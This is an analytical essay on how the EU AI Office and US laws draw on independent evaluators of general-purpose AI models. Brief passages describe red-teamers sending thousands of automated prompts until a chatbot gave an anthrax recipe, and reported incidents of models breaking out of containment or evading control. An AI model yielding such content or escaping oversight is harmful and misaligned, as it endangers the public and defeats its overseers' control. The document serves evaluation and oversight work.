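# Networks of independent evaluators for general-purpose AI, and how they could support regulators

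## Why a regulator would use outside evaluators

A network of independent evaluators is a group of separate organisations that test AI models and share tasks, methods or standards with one another. A regulator can draw on such a network when it has to judge models that it did not build and cannot easily test alone. The European Union is the main example. Under its AI Act, the AI Office, which is part of the European Commission, supervises the most capable models. It is an open question whether the office should rely on outside evaluators or hire enough people to do the testing itself.

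### The models and the tests

A general-purpose AI model, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude, can do a wide range of tasks and be built into other firms' products. The provider is the company that develops the model, or has it developed, and places it on the market under its own name. To decide which models fall under the rules, the European Commission starts with the amount of computation used in training. Its *General FAQ* gives an indicative threshold of 10^23 floating point operations (single arithmetic steps) for models that can generate language, or turn text into images or video.

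Providers of a smaller group of models have extra duties because those models pose systemic risk. The legal definition, reprinted in an annotated edition of *Article 92* of the Act, centres on large-scale risks specific to the capabilities of the most advanced models. Such a risk must have a significant impact on the EU market, either through the model's reach or through harm to interests such as public health, security and fundamental rights. It must also be able to spread through the products that firms build on the model. In practice, a model is treated as posing systemic risk once its training takes more than 10^25 operations, unless the provider persuades the Commission otherwise. The Commission can also designate models below that threshold, which it is reviewing, according to the European Commission's *General-purpose AI obligations under the AI Act*.

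A model evaluation is a structured test of what a model can do, tends to do, or can be prevented from doing. The New York Times' *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) describes tests by Britain's AI Security Institute, a government research body. One is a 32-step attack on a corporate network that would usually take a skilled human hacker 20 hours. Testers can record how many steps a model completes and how long it takes. The institute found that models from Anthropic and OpenAI could finish the attack much faster than a skilled human would. Other tests probe a model's safeguards. When a chatbot refused to explain how to make anthrax, the institute's testers used an algorithm to send it thousands of prompts until it gave a recipe.

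### What the AI Act requires and allows

Since 2 August 2025, Article 55 of the Act has placed extra duties on providers of models with systemic risk. According to the European Commission's summary, providers must evaluate the model with standardised protocols and state-of-the-art tools, including by deliberately attacking it and documenting the results. They must also assess and reduce systemic risks at EU level, report serious incidents to the AI Office, and protect the model and its hardware against theft and misuse. Providers of models already on the market on 2 August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply.

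The Commission's powers to enforce these duties began a year later, on 2 August 2026. They are set out in four articles, available in the Commission's online AI Act Explorer. *Article 91* lets the Commission request documents and any other information it needs to assess compliance. If that information is insufficient, or there is a systemic risk to investigate, *Article 92* lets the AI Office evaluate the model. The Commission may appoint independent experts to carry out the evaluation and may request access to the model, including source code. *Article 93* lets it require a provider to comply, to mitigate a risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. *Article 101* lets it fine a provider up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, on grounds that include refusing access for an evaluation.

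The AI Office prefers to start with technical dialogues with providers, according to the European Commission's *The Commissions' enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*. But Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* reports that the office also sent formal requests for information on 29 August 2026, some of them about external evaluations.

Article 93 lets the Commission require a provider to mitigate a systemic risk if an evaluation under Article 92 has raised "serious and substantiated concern". Someone therefore has to run that evaluation well enough to persuade a company that knows the model far better than the regulator does.

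### What counts as a network

A network is a group of separate bodies that keep their own staff and premises but divide up tasks, use common methods or work to common standards. The AI Office has convened one, its Network of Evaluators, since December 2024.

A network of evaluators differs from a single public institute, an advisory committee and a market of auditors. The AI Security Institute is a single public institute, with its own testers and more than 100 technical staff under one management. An advisory committee gives opinions but does not run a testing programme. The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) describes the Scientific panel, a group of 60 independent experts who support enforcement, as an "expert advisory body", though the Commission may appoint individual members to carry out an evaluation. In a market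 of auditors, each firm sells its services to a client and competes with the others, so it has no particular reason to share its methods.

Real arrangements mix these types. The British institute, for instance, also gives outside researchers more than £15 million in grants, which makes it something of a hub.

### The case for a network, and the objections

The usual argument for a network has four premises, some stronger than others: providers have a conflict of interest, the regulator has too few staff, no single body covers all the risks, and demand for tests comes in bursts.

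The easiest reason to accept is that providers have a conflict of interest when they test their own models. At a workshop covered in Stanford HAI's *Strengthening AI Accountability Through Better Third Party Evaluations* (2024), Rumman Chowdhury, the chief executive of Humane Intelligence, said the standard practice is that companies "write their own tests and they grade themselves". Martino Lena (2026), in *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices*, points out that a provider also decides what "safe" means, what counts as a conclusive evaluation and when to stop testing, and that nobody compels it to disclose these as decisions. Even a provider that makes all of these decisions in good faith could end up with a test that its model was always likely to pass.

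But outsiders can have the same problem. Thurnherr, Trager and colleagues observe in *Who Should Develop Which AI Evaluations?* that an evaluator that depends on repeat business from AI companies has a reason to assess them favourably. The premise therefore supports using evaluators that are financially as well as formally independent of the provider, and a public institute's independence is at least as secure as a network's.

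The AI Office is also short of staff. According to a Commission official cited in *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026), it had 145 staff in July 2026, including 38 in the AI safety team and 34 in regulation and compliance. The Commission has proposed 38 more posts, subject to the 2027 budget. Transformer's *Hiring struggles are plaguing the EU AI Office* gives practical reasons for the slow growth as of autumn 2025. Advertised salaries ranged from $55,000 to $120,000, while technical staff at top companies can easily earn seven figures. Hiring took several months, and recruits had to be EU citizens. The post of lead scientific adviser was still vacant, although applications had closed in December 2024. The Commission had filled it by August 2026.

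The office does have specialists. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology, told the European Parliament that most of the 40-odd people in the safety unit have technical backgrounds, particularly in cybersecurity (Pisonero Hernández, *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office*). But the unit is not growing quickly, as *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (Uuk, 2026) relays a figure of about 40 again in October.

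One objection to using outside evaluators is that a regulator short of staff should hire more, as Britain has done. The AI Security Institute has £66 million a year and can recruit people of nearly all nationalities for many technical roles, according to Transformer. The New York Times reports that it pays staff below the senior ranks up to £145,000, which is more than the AI Office offers but still far less than companies do. On this view, the AI Office's weakness comes from EU hiring rules and budgets, and politicians should change those instead of relying on a network to work around them.

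A second objection cuts deeper, I think it is fair to say of any network: it does not create evaluators.

 

Christoph (2026), in *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*, calls the AI Office's unit for general-purpose models small and the pool of qualified independent evaluators "thinner still". If so, a network, the providers and the public institutes are all competing for the same few people. The best argument for a network despite this shortage is that European experts often prefer London, Paris or Amsterdam to Brussels, and a network can draw on people who would never take a Commission post.

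*Public vs Private Bodies* (Stein, Gandhi and colleagues, 2024) makes the fullest case for permanent in-house capacity. It compares nine mostly American auditing regimes in high-risk industries and splits an audit into three steps: developing the test, collecting the evidence and judging it. In aviation, public bodies are heavily involved in all three steps. For radio device security, private auditors collect and judge the evidence, and the public body judges only the auditors. Public involvement tends to be greater where information is sensitive, claims are costly to verify, risks are uncertain and third parties could suffer serious harm.

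Advanced AI fits that description, so Stein and colleagues recommend that public bodies take a direct part in safety-critical model evaluations, especially those that require some access to a model's internals. They think a jurisdiction the size of the EU might need hundreds of employees for this. Private evaluators, under public oversight, may be more efficient at auditing a company's governance and security, and at "black-box" tests, in which the tester can only send inputs to the model and read its outputs. The study describes how existing regimes divide the work but does not measure which division works best, and its staffing figure is a rough first estimate. Even so, it gives reason to doubt any plan to let a network replace the regulator's own testers.

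The range of AI risks is a weaker reason to use outside evaluators than it looks, because one organisation can evidently cover much of that range if it has the money. The risks that the European Commission says providers must address include hacking, manipulation of people, loss of human control over models, damage to fundamental rights, and incidents with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear materials. Britain's AI Security Institute works on most of these. Its research covers cyber misuse, human influence and the ability of models to evade control, and its *Frontier AI Trends Report* compares models with PhD-level experts on laboratory protocols in chemistry and biology, and grades cyber tasks from novice to expert. The reason is stronger for a safety unit of about 40 people with a leaning towards cybersecurity, which will struggle to cover the same range.

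There is little direct evidence that regulators need outside evaluators to handle bursts of demand. Such bursts are plausible under the law, since an alert from the Scientific panel can prompt an unscheduled evaluation. Stein and colleagues hold that a high volume of audits requires private support, but their argument concerns steady demand, and they expect public bodies to do more of the work themselves where developers and new models are few. A standing team handled the best-known rush job, which weakens the case for outside evaluators. Anthropic announced its Mythos model in April 2026 and withheld it from the public because of its hacking ability, and the British institute released its findings six days later, according to The New York Times. Outside evaluators may well be least available at such a moment, because the provider wants them too.

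A better argument for having several bodies is that if one lost its funding, others with different sources of money would continue some testing. Thurnherr and colleagues warn that a public institute can become a single point of failure in this way. Separate organisations could also repeat one another's work, which is useful while the field's methods are still young.

### Which tests suit outsiders

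A regulator can develop some evaluations itself and leave others to outside evaluators. The memo by Thurnherr and colleagues, co-led by Robert Trager, co-director of the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, divides this work test by test. Development means working out how a harm might happen, turning that into questions a test can answer, writing the tasks and setting the scoring rules. Running the test and interpreting the results are separate from development, though not entirely, because an evaluator often needs to know how a test was developed to interpret its results. The memo compares four approaches to development.

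| Who develops the evaluation | Strengths | Weaknesses |
|---|---|---|
| A public institute alone | Independence, information security, access to classified material | Expensive; does little for outside evaluators |
| A public institute with contracted experts | Specialist knowledge, easier oversight, access to classified material | Expensive; takes coordination |
| Third parties with grants from public bodies or AI companies | Replication, room for experimental methods, growth of the field | Less quality control and public accountability |
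| The AI company itself | High expertise at low cost | Conflict of interest, less oversight |

To decide who should develop a given test, Thurnherr and colleagues first ask who is capable of it, which depends on the expertise required, the cost, access to the model and any need for security clearance. Among those who are capable, they ask who would be quickest and who is independent enough for the risk at stake. If the best-placed developer's interests diverge from the public's, they also ask whether a public body could detect that the test does not work, and how long that would take.

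In one of the memo's worked examples, evaluators test whether a model can give detailed instructions for advanced biological weapons, using extensive access to the model and a determined effort to bring out its full ability. Developing this test may require classified information, so the work belongs inside a public institute. In another example, they test whether a model helps people towards such weapons with information that is already public. A suitable method is a human uplift study, which measures how much a model helps people with a relevant task. This requires biological expertise but no classified information or special access, so the memo recommends funding several third parties, and perhaps requiring companies to develop tests that others can verify. It recommends the same for black-box tests of cyber misuse.

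Biological weapons therefore fall on both sides of the line. The division depends more on secrecy and depth of access than on the field, which is a problem for any plan that simply assigns biology to one member of a network and hacking to another.

Staff of Apollo Research and SecureBio, which develop evaluations themselves, helped write the memo, as did someone from the British institute, so the contributors have interests on both sides of the question. They concede that several of their criteria depend on matters nobody has studied enough, such as the scale of particular risks. The condition about detecting a bad test is probably the hardest for the AI Office to meet. The technical staff in its safety unit lean towards cybersecurity, so it is better placed to spot a flawed hacking test than a flawed study of how much a chatbot helps novices in biology.

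## Four ways the European Commission brings in evaluators

The European Commission draws on outside expertise about general-purpose models in four ways. It convenes the Network of Evaluators, takes advice from the Scientific panel, can appoint experts to evaluate a model on its behalf, and pays contractors to build and run tests. The differences matter in law. A provider is free to ignore criticism from a member of the Network, but an evaluation by an appointed expert can lead to an order to withdraw a model.

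| Arrangement | Who belongs | How they join | Who pays | Legal effect of their findings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Network of Evaluators | Organisations and individual experts | Consent at one of two workshops | The workshop calls mention no payment | None |
| Scientific panel | 60 individuals | Public call | The Commission, for tasks the AI Office requests | A majority alert obliges the AI Office to decide whether to act |
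| Appointed experts | Individuals or organisations | Call, direct appointment from the panel, or procurement | The rules on appointment set no fee | Can support an order to a provider |
| Contractors | Companies, non-profits and research institutes | Tender | The Commission, about €9 million in total | None of their own |

### The Network of Evaluators

The Network grew out of an online workshop on 13 December 2024. The European AI Office's *Call for evaluators* asked applicants for abstracts of papers they had already published on evaluating models with systemic risk, on topics ranging from chemical weapons and hacking to discrimination, privacy and disinformation. Applicants had to be registered organisations or university research groups with experience in the field, and the office chose among them by technical quality, relevance and fit with its mission. Applications closed on 8 December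 and invitations were due on 11 December. The office had only three days to choose, so an invitation is weak evidence that a group could run a test to the standard a regulator needs. More than 70 organisations took part, according to the European Commission's *EU's AI-kontor afholder workshop med fysisk fremmøde*, the Danish version of its notice for the next workshop.

For the second workshop, held in Brussels on 28 April 2025, organisations submitted evaluations, and independent reviewers compared these beforehand with criteria for a proportionate assessment of systemic risk. A proportionate assessment demands enough testing, but no more than its aim requires. The plan for the day was to discuss the criteria and find out where they needed work. More than 50 organisations attended, according to Irregular, a security company whose chief executive spoke in the session on hacking. The Commission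 has announced that staff of the AI Office and of the Joint Research Centre, its science service, later published a paper in *Science* on proportionality in risk evaluations.

The European Commission's *Call for participants* (2026) defines members of the Network as individuals or organisations that agreed to join when taking part in either workshop. On that definition, evaluators that attended neither workshop cannot join, however good they are, including any founded since April 2025. The known privileges of membership are small. For a workshop that the AI Office planned for July 2026 on the qualifications of evaluators whom providers hire, members with a focus on that topic could state their membership instead of making a full application.

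The Commission describes the members as research institutions, businesses and public bodies. The eligibility rules in the 2024 call did not require them to be independent of providers. That makes sense for a forum on methods, since people who have tested models for a company know things outsiders do not, but the same rules would be a poor way to choose who investigates that company.

The Network's purpose has stayed vague. Bertuzzi (2025) reported in *AI model providers see EU Commission build ‘network of evaluators’* that the Commission had yet to formalise the Network's role, and that the Network might produce a shortlist of qualified reviewers for companies and the Commission to hire. Two months later, according to Bertuzzi (2025) in *AI providers see EU network of model evaluators peer-review external evaluations*, the Commission told EU lawmakers that the peer reviews at the April workshop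 would inform an implementing act (a piece of secondary legislation) and that it planned no more workshops. He added that peer review might deepen AI companies' worries about confidentiality.

The act that best fits this description is the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026). The three articles in its chapter on evaluations cover access to models and the choice of experts. They set no criteria for a good or proportionate test, although that was the subject of the April workshop. The regulation provides for a list of experts, but the Commission would fill it through a separate call, so members of the Network would have to apply like anyone else. For now the Network looks more like a contact list than a testing body, since its members have no duty to do anything. It is still useful, particularly for an office short of staff.

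### The Scientific panel

The Scientific panel has a firmer basis, because Article 68 of the AI Act provides for it. Under *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/454* (2025), experts sit in a personal capacity for renewable two-year terms, and they may not work for a provider or have a contract with one that could affect their independence. The Commission took applications from 16 June to 14 September 2025, according to Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission closes consultation on selection of experts for scientific panel*. It announced the appointments on 1 June 2026 in *AI Act enforcement gets independent expert support* (2026). On the same day it appointed a separate Advisory Forum, which gives broader advice and includes industry and civil society.

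At least four-fifths of the panel's experts must be nationals of an EU country, Iceland, Liechtenstein or Norway, with no more than three from any one of these countries. Each country should also have at least one expert, provided that a suitable candidate applies and the panel still covers the necessary fields. The European Commission's *AI Scientific Panel* lists the members' nationalities, and 49 of the 60 are from these countries, one more than the minimum. The other 11 include Yoshua Bengio of Canada and Miles Brundage of the United States. The quotas could exclude some good candidates in a field with so few specialists. However, the panel lets the Commission get help from some non-EU citizens, whom the AI Office could not recruit.

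Most members are academics, and most will serve on the panel part-time. For each task, the Commission can appoint two contributors and a rapporteur to lead the work. It pays these three only if the AI Office requested the task, though it reimburses travel for panel activities generally.

The panel's strongest power is the qualified alert, a formal warning to the AI Office about a systemic risk. An alert needs a simple majority of members, which means 31 people when all 60 seats are filled. Once the office has a complete alert, it has two weeks to decide whether to use its powers to request information, evaluate the model or impose measures on the provider. It can also close the alert without doing any of these. If the office first asks for more information, the two weeks start when that information arrives.

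So an alert requires a decision but not an investigation. Panel members can prepare an alert on their own initiative, but the rule on pay covers only tasks that the AI Office requests. They would apparently have to do this work unpaid and then persuade about half the panel to agree. The Commission justifies requiring a majority vote by pointing to the consequences an alert can have for a provider, which is reasonable but does not explain why the preparation should be unpaid.

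Members can also ask the Commission to demand documents from a provider. A rapporteur needs the backing of a third of the panel, or 20 members, and must show that the task is impossible without the documents. The AI Office then decides whether the request is necessary and proportionate. If the Commission obtains the documents, only the rapporteur and the two contributors may see them, for a limited time.

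The panel has started by giving advice. It held a special meeting on 9 October 2026 on incidents in which companies lost control of models, how well people can monitor models, and models that improve themselves. Its members then contributed questions to the AI Office's requests for information to OpenAI and Anthropic, according to the European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting*. The office asked both companies about every case in which a model had broken out of containment, whether the EU was affected, and what they had changed since. Contributing questions does not in itself entitle the panel to read the answers, because the regulation sets out access only for requests that the panel initiates.

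The panel discussed the scope of its initial work at its regular meeting on 23 November, the first that members attended in person. The scope covers evaluations, hacking, manipulation and sociotechnical risks (broadly, those that come from the way people and institutions use models), weapons, and loss of control. Nearly six months after its appointment, the panel was still deciding what to work on, although it had already been useful in an emergency.

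### Experts whom the Commission appoints

An appointed expert's findings do not bind a provider, but an evaluation under Article 92 counts as the Commission's own and can justify an order to reduce a systemic risk. None of the other three arrangements leads as directly to such an order.

The European Commission adopted the rules on appointment on 20 July 2026, less than two weeks before its enforcement powers began. Article 4 gives it three options:

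- It can publish a call for expressions of interest with its own selection criteria. It may use the applications to set up a standing list, and may then pick experts from that list without any further selection.
- It can directly appoint members of the Scientific panel.
- It can hire experts through a procurement procedure under the EU's financial rules.

A standing list would be most valuable when the Commission needs evaluators quickly, because it could check candidates' credentials in advance. Without such a list, the panel is the quickest source of experts. The Commission has already vetted the panel's members and can appoint one without a call or tender.

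This route is fast, but panel members are individuals, and a thorough evaluation of an advanced model usually takes a team, computing power, specialised software and secure premises. The regulation seems to allow for organisations too, since some of its conditions would make little sense otherwise. For example, to judge an expert's independence, the Commission must consider shared ownership, governance, management and staff, as well as recent contracts with providers. It must also assess the expert's information security before appointing them. An established testing organisation could probably pass that assessment more easily than a professor working alone.

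Appointing a panel member also raises a question of prejudgement. Under the 2025 regulation, the Commission must check whether the appointment would compromise a task the member is already doing for the panel, and if so give that task to someone else. The rule does not cover a member who votes for an alert about a model and is then appointed to evaluate it. Experts' general duty to be impartial may be enough, but a provider facing an order would still have an obvious complaint. The Commission could avoid this by choosing a member who took no part in the alert.

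### Contractors

The AI Office's largest known purchase of outside help is a tender for technical assistance on AI safety. In the notice, the European Commission's *Artificial Intelligence Act*, it divides the work into six lots. Five of them each deal with one kind of systemic risk:

1. chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) risks
2. hacking, which the notice calls cyber offence
3. loss of control
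4. harmful manipulation
5. sociotechnical risks

The contractors for these five lots have similar tasks. They hold workshops with the AI Office to work out how a harm could occur and at what threshold it becomes a concern. They build new tests that remain private to the Commission, and fit existing public tests into the same framework. They write a standard procedure and a reporting template, and brief the office on new models, incidents and methods. They also carry out complex evaluations on demand, including human uplift studies and red-teaming, in which testers try to make a model misbehave. Lot 6 covers software, cloud support and methods for testing models as agents, on tasks where they take many steps and use tools.

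The private tests may be the most valuable part. Once a test is public, its questions can enter a model's training data and a provider can prepare for them, so a regulator that relied only on published tests might measure how well the provider had prepared.

Shortly before the tender opened, the Future of Life Institute's *The EU AI Act Newsletter #77* put its budget at €9,080,000, while *Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025), on the Romanian tender site licitatia.ro, lists an estimated value of €9,330,000 for the July 2025 notice. The money comes from the Digital Europe Programme, an EU funding scheme, according to BABL AI's *EU AI Office Opens €9 Million Tender for GPAI Safety Monitoring* (2025).

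Nine million euros over three years is a small budget for this amount of work. It comes to about €3 million a year, or roughly €500,000 a year for each lot if the AI Office divided it evenly, which it may not have done. Britain's AI Security Institute has a budget many times larger, although the comparison is somewhat unfair because the institute does its own research, while the contractors add to the AI Office's own staff. Even so, the office will not be able to order many serious uplift studies, because each one requires recruiting and supervising many participants.

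The best-documented award is Lot 1. FAR.AI, a non-profit that researches AI safety, leads the consortium, according to its announcement, *FAR.AI Selected to Lead EU AI Act CBRN Risk Consortium* (2026). Its partners are SecureBio, which assesses biological threats, and SaferAI, which works on governance and risk modelling. Three subcontractors will also contribute: GovAI on threat modelling, Nemesys Insights on CBRN weapons and EquiStamp on evaluation engineering. Over three years, they will provide risk models, tests and assessments of leading AI models.

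For its share of the work, SecureBio will use existing tests, such as its Virology Capabilities Test, and write new ones for biological threats those miss (SecureBio, 2026). It will also compare models with human experts on the same tasks and build the infrastructure to run the tests consistently. SecureBio had earlier won a contract from the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, an American government body, so European and American regulators are buying biology tests from the same non-profit. That could make results easier to compare, but a blind spot in SecureBio's methods might affect both regulators.

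Technopolis Group, a consultancy, is responsible for Lot 5, which covers sociotechnical risks. It works with the research organisation TNO, Algorithm Audit, Wik-Consult, Spark, and academics from Leiden and Oxford. The project runs from January 2026 to the end of 2028. Technopolis previously helped the AI Office prepare the Code of Practice, which sets out how providers can show that they comply with the Act.

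The Commission has hired METR, EquiStamp and Epoch AI to work on loss of control, according to The Irish Times' *‘You should freak out’* (2026). METR is a research non-profit in Berkeley that investigates whether AI could cause catastrophic harm, and Epoch AI is a non-profit that tracks AI developments. The newspaper does not name the tender, but the subject and the late-2025 award date both match Lot 3.

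The work is divided into six lots, but some evaluators work on more than one. EquiStamp works on both CBRN risks and loss of control, and FAR.AI is also a subcontractor on Lot 4, where it will do red-teaming for manipulation.

The tender also indicates how long procurement takes. The Romanian site dates the notice to 10 July 2025, bids closed on 25 August, and Technopolis held its first project meeting in January 2026. Half a year is reasonable for a three-year contract but would be far too slow in an emergency, so the Commission could hardly start such a tender after a qualified alert and expect experts in time.

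A contract to build tests does not in itself give anyone a right to see inside a model. Contractors can test whatever is publicly available or whatever a provider agrees to show them, but compulsory access requires a Commission decision under Article 92. The Commission might be able to appoint an existing contractor as an expert, because Article 4 allows appointment after a procurement procedure and the AI Office chose its contractors through a tender. But the tender closed nearly a year before the regulation existed, and it is unclear from Article 4 whether an earlier procedure counts. A cautious Commission would make a separate appointment and check the contractor's independence again, because a provider resisting an order would probably look for a mistake in the appointment.

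### One organisation in several roles

METR is a good test of whether these distinctions work in practice. It holds a Commission contract and, as The Irish Times reports, has worked with OpenAI, Anthropic and Amazon. METR's *June 2026 progress report* (2026) lists a pre-release evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and a review of Anthropic's assessment of the risks from automated research. Suppose it had also agreed to join the Network at one of the two workshops.

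Membership of the Network would change very little for METR. METR would gain no authority over providers and could keep working with them. The Commission hired METR as a contractor despite that work. The Scientific panel has no seats for organisations, but a METR employee could apply. That person would not be a provider's employee, but would have to declare METR's work with providers as an interest.

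The rules are stricter if the Commission wants METR to evaluate an OpenAI model under Article 92, because it must then consider any contracts METR has had with OpenAI or any other provider over at least the previous 12 months. The regulation does not disqualify experts for having such contracts, but an organisation that tested one of OpenAI's models in 2026 would be an awkward choice to investigate the company in early 2027.

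METR could therefore be suitable to develop a test for loss of control but unsuitable to run it on a particular company's model. This is sensible because organisations that have worked closely with providers tend to know how those providers' models fail, and the Commission would lose a lot by refusing their help altogether. The Commission could have its own staff or another evaluator run METR's test, provided it can find one with the necessary skill.

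The private tests are harder to deal with. A contractor that writes them knows the questions, and if it also works with a provider, it is helping a company whose models will be tested on them. Even if nobody leaks anything, the contractor's advice about which weaknesses to look for could easily overlap with what the Commission's test measures. The contractor could reduce the problem by giving the two jobs to separate teams, but a small non-profit may not have enough people for that.

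### Coordination between the four

The AI Office, or the Commission above it, has a role in all four arrangements. It chose the participants in the Network's workshops, supervises the contractors and decides when to appoint an expert. It and the Joint Research Centre also provide the panel's secretariat, which manages conflicts of interest and handles requests for help from national authorities.

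The groups have few written links to each other. The Commission can appoint panel members as evaluators, and has a rule for reassigning their other tasks when it does. The panel can also advise on evaluation methods. None of the three main texts mentions the Network. The tender notice also doesn't mention the panel, and the regulation on the panel doesn't mention the contractors. The rules on appointed experts refer to both the panel and procurement.

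The gap matters most between the panel and the contractors, because their work overlaps. The topics the panel discussed in November are largely those of the tender, and contractors had by then spent most of a year on at least some of them. The panel could usefully check the contractors' work, for instance by judging whether the thresholds the CBRN consortium proposes are too high. The existing rules already allow the AI Office to request and pay for such checks. The European Commission's account of the November meeting does not mention the contractors, so the two groups may already be exchanging work or may be duplicating it.

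Each of the five contractor teams has to write a procedure and a reporting template for its own risk. Unless the AI Office aligns them, it could receive five reports on the same model in different formats, with different definitions of a high score. The software from Lot 6 should help with running the tests, but the teams will still need to agree on what the scores mean.

The contractors are closer to a working network than the Network of Evaluators is, because they have assigned tasks, deadlines and funding. But they are connected to each other mainly through the AI Office, whose small safety unit has to read everything they produce.

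If the office decided to act on an alert, the panel's secretariat would appoint a rapporteur and two contributors to advise the Commission on its measures. The regulations leave open who would then test the model, so the office would have to choose among its own staff, a panel member and an organisation that might recently have worked for the provider.

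## Licensed evaluators and who pays them

When the European Commission appoints an expert under Article 92, it chooses the evaluator and takes responsibility for the result. American legislators have mostly preferred licensing, in which the government decides which organisations are qualified and each company hires one of them, usually at its own expense.

In the United States, a licensed evaluator is called an independent verification organisation (IVO). *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) defines an IVO as a licensed, independent body of experts that impartially assesses whether an AI system meets specific criteria for safety, risk and trustworthiness. Licensing suits a regulator with few staff, because the regulator can vet a handful of organisations instead of finding an evaluator for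 every case. However, the regulator no longer chooses who examines which company.

### What the American laws require

California, Connecticut and Illinois each passed a law on outside evaluation in 2026, and a federal bill, the FRONTIER Act, would go further than any of them.

| Law or bill | Who may evaluate | Who approves them | Is evaluation compulsory? | Who pays | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
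| California SB 813 | Designated IVOs | Government Operations Agency | No | The assessed company may, at market rates | Signed 9 September 2026; criteria due by 1 January 2028 |
| Connecticut HB 5222 | Up to five IVOs | Department of Consumer Protection | No | Not specified | Passed May 2026; pilot provisions take effect 1 October 2027 |
| Illinois SB 315 | Any competent third party without a financial interest in the developer | Nobody | Yes, every year for large developers | The developer may | Signed 6 July 2026; audits start in 2028 |
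| FRONTIER Act | Licensed IVOs | Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security | Yes, at least every six months for very large developers | Not specified, but the developer hires the IVO | Introduced July 2026; not law |

California and Connecticut approve evaluators, but using one is voluntary. Illinois requires companies to use an evaluator but does not license any. Only the federal bill would both license evaluators and require companies to use them, so no company yet has to use a licensed evaluator.

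The California law, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), gives the agency until 2028 to publish its criteria for IVOs. That deadline applies only to the agency, though Kalkar and colleagues treat it as the deadline for organisations to obtain the designation. In a lawsuit over harm from an AI system, an audit that followed one of the state's identified standards counts as relevant evidence but does not decide the case.

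Under the first version of the bill, the Attorney General would have designated private regulators, according to CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026). Courts would have presumed that a developer certified by one of them had taken reasonable care, unless the plaintiff proved otherwise. Legislators dropped that presumption, so developers now have little reason to volunteer apart from their reputation. California also passed a companion law, AB 1405, that creates a registry of AI auditors, as CIO Dive reports.

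Connecticut still offers companies a modest legal benefit. Under the Connecticut General Assembly's *Public Act No. 26-100* (2026), a company can use its verification as evidence when a private party sues over injury or property damage, but not when the state brings the case. The company loses this benefit if it acted recklessly, misled the IVO or skipped a correction the IVO required. Applicants propose their own definition of acceptable risk, measures and targets for each harm, and the department decides whether to approve them. Kalkar and colleagues overstate the state's role when they describe it as setting the standards. The department must evaluate the pilot by the end of 2028, only 15 months after the provisions take effect, so it may have few results to judge.

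Illinois was the third state to regulate large AI developers in this way, after California and New York, and the first of the three to require an independent audit, according to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026). The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* requires audits of developers that have more than $500 million in annual revenue and train models using more than 10^26 operations. The auditor checks whether the developer has published a plan for managing catastrophic risk, followed it and met the law's other transparency duties, so a company with a weak plan could still pass. Failing to get an audit can cost up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

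Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced the federal bill, which grew out of a broader draft called the Great American AI Act (Washington Examiner's *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House*). In September it was pending before the House Committee on Energy and Commerce, according to LegiScan's *US HB9925*, and in October Kalkar and colleagues still listed its status as introduced.

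The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) has two levels of outside scrutiny. Large developers would need an annual audit much like the one in Illinois. Very large developers, with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI development spending over three years, would also have to retain a licensed IVO. The IVO would judge whether the company's precautions are good enough and whether the company follows them. The bill does not expressly require the IVO to test a model, although the IVO would probably need test results to judge whether the precautions are good enough.

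To get a licence, an organisation would submit its methods, its staff's qualifications and proof of its independence from the AI industry. If it later found an imminent catastrophic risk, it would have 72 hours to refer the matter to the Secretary of Commerce, who could suspend the model. The post of the official who would grant licences does not exist yet. *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office* points out that a single line in the Act's definitions would create it.

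Under the bill, precautions are adequate if a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. This is a strange thing to ask a private evaluator to judge. A biologist can estimate how much a model would help someone make a weapon, but weighing that against the model's value to everyone else is a political judgement. Kalkar and colleagues would have the IVO supply evidence and leave regulators, courts, insurers and buyers to decide what to do about it.

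The federal bill might also stop the Illinois audits before they begin. The *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan lists the Illinois law among the state laws targeted by the bill's pre-emption clause.

### Does payment by the company weaken scrutiny?

Kalkar and colleagues think a company should pay for its evaluation but should not choose its evaluator. An evaluator that wants repeat business has a reason to be lenient, and they point out that a company can also look for whichever evaluator seems most likely to be lenient. Their main example is credit ratings before the 2008 financial crisis. Banks paid agencies to rate their securities, and a bank that failed to get the top rating from one agency could try another. Investors relied on those ratings, which did not reflect the risk of the mortgages behind the securities.

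That is one case from another industry, so it is worth checking whether the same conditions hold for AI.

Evaluators would depend financially on their clients. *Congress moves at tech pace*, a commentary on the FRONTIER Act, puts the number of very large developers at roughly five. If five IVOs shared that market equally, each would have one client, and an IVO that lost its client would lose all its income from the compulsory assessments.

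Whether a company could shop around for an evaluator depends on how many IVOs there are. With only one or two, an evaluator could be strict without losing business, because the company would have to hire somebody. Fathom, which the California Senate Rules Committee's *SB 813* (2026) lists as the source of the California bill, wants a competitive market in which verifiers keep improving their methods. Competition may well lead to better methods, but it also lets a dissatisfied company switch to another verifier. Nothing in the federal bill's section on IVOs stops a developer from replacing one, though later regulations might.

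The bill does stop a developer from hiding a bad report and commissioning a more favorable one, because the IVO must send each report to the government and the developer at the same time.

Leniency would be hard to detect, because an evaluator could overlook serious weaknesses for years without a catastrophe exposing it. The Illinois law and the federal bill both define a catastrophe as a single incident that causes more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in property damage. The Under Secretary could order a further assessment to check the evaluator's findings, which would help if the office had the staff to read them closely.

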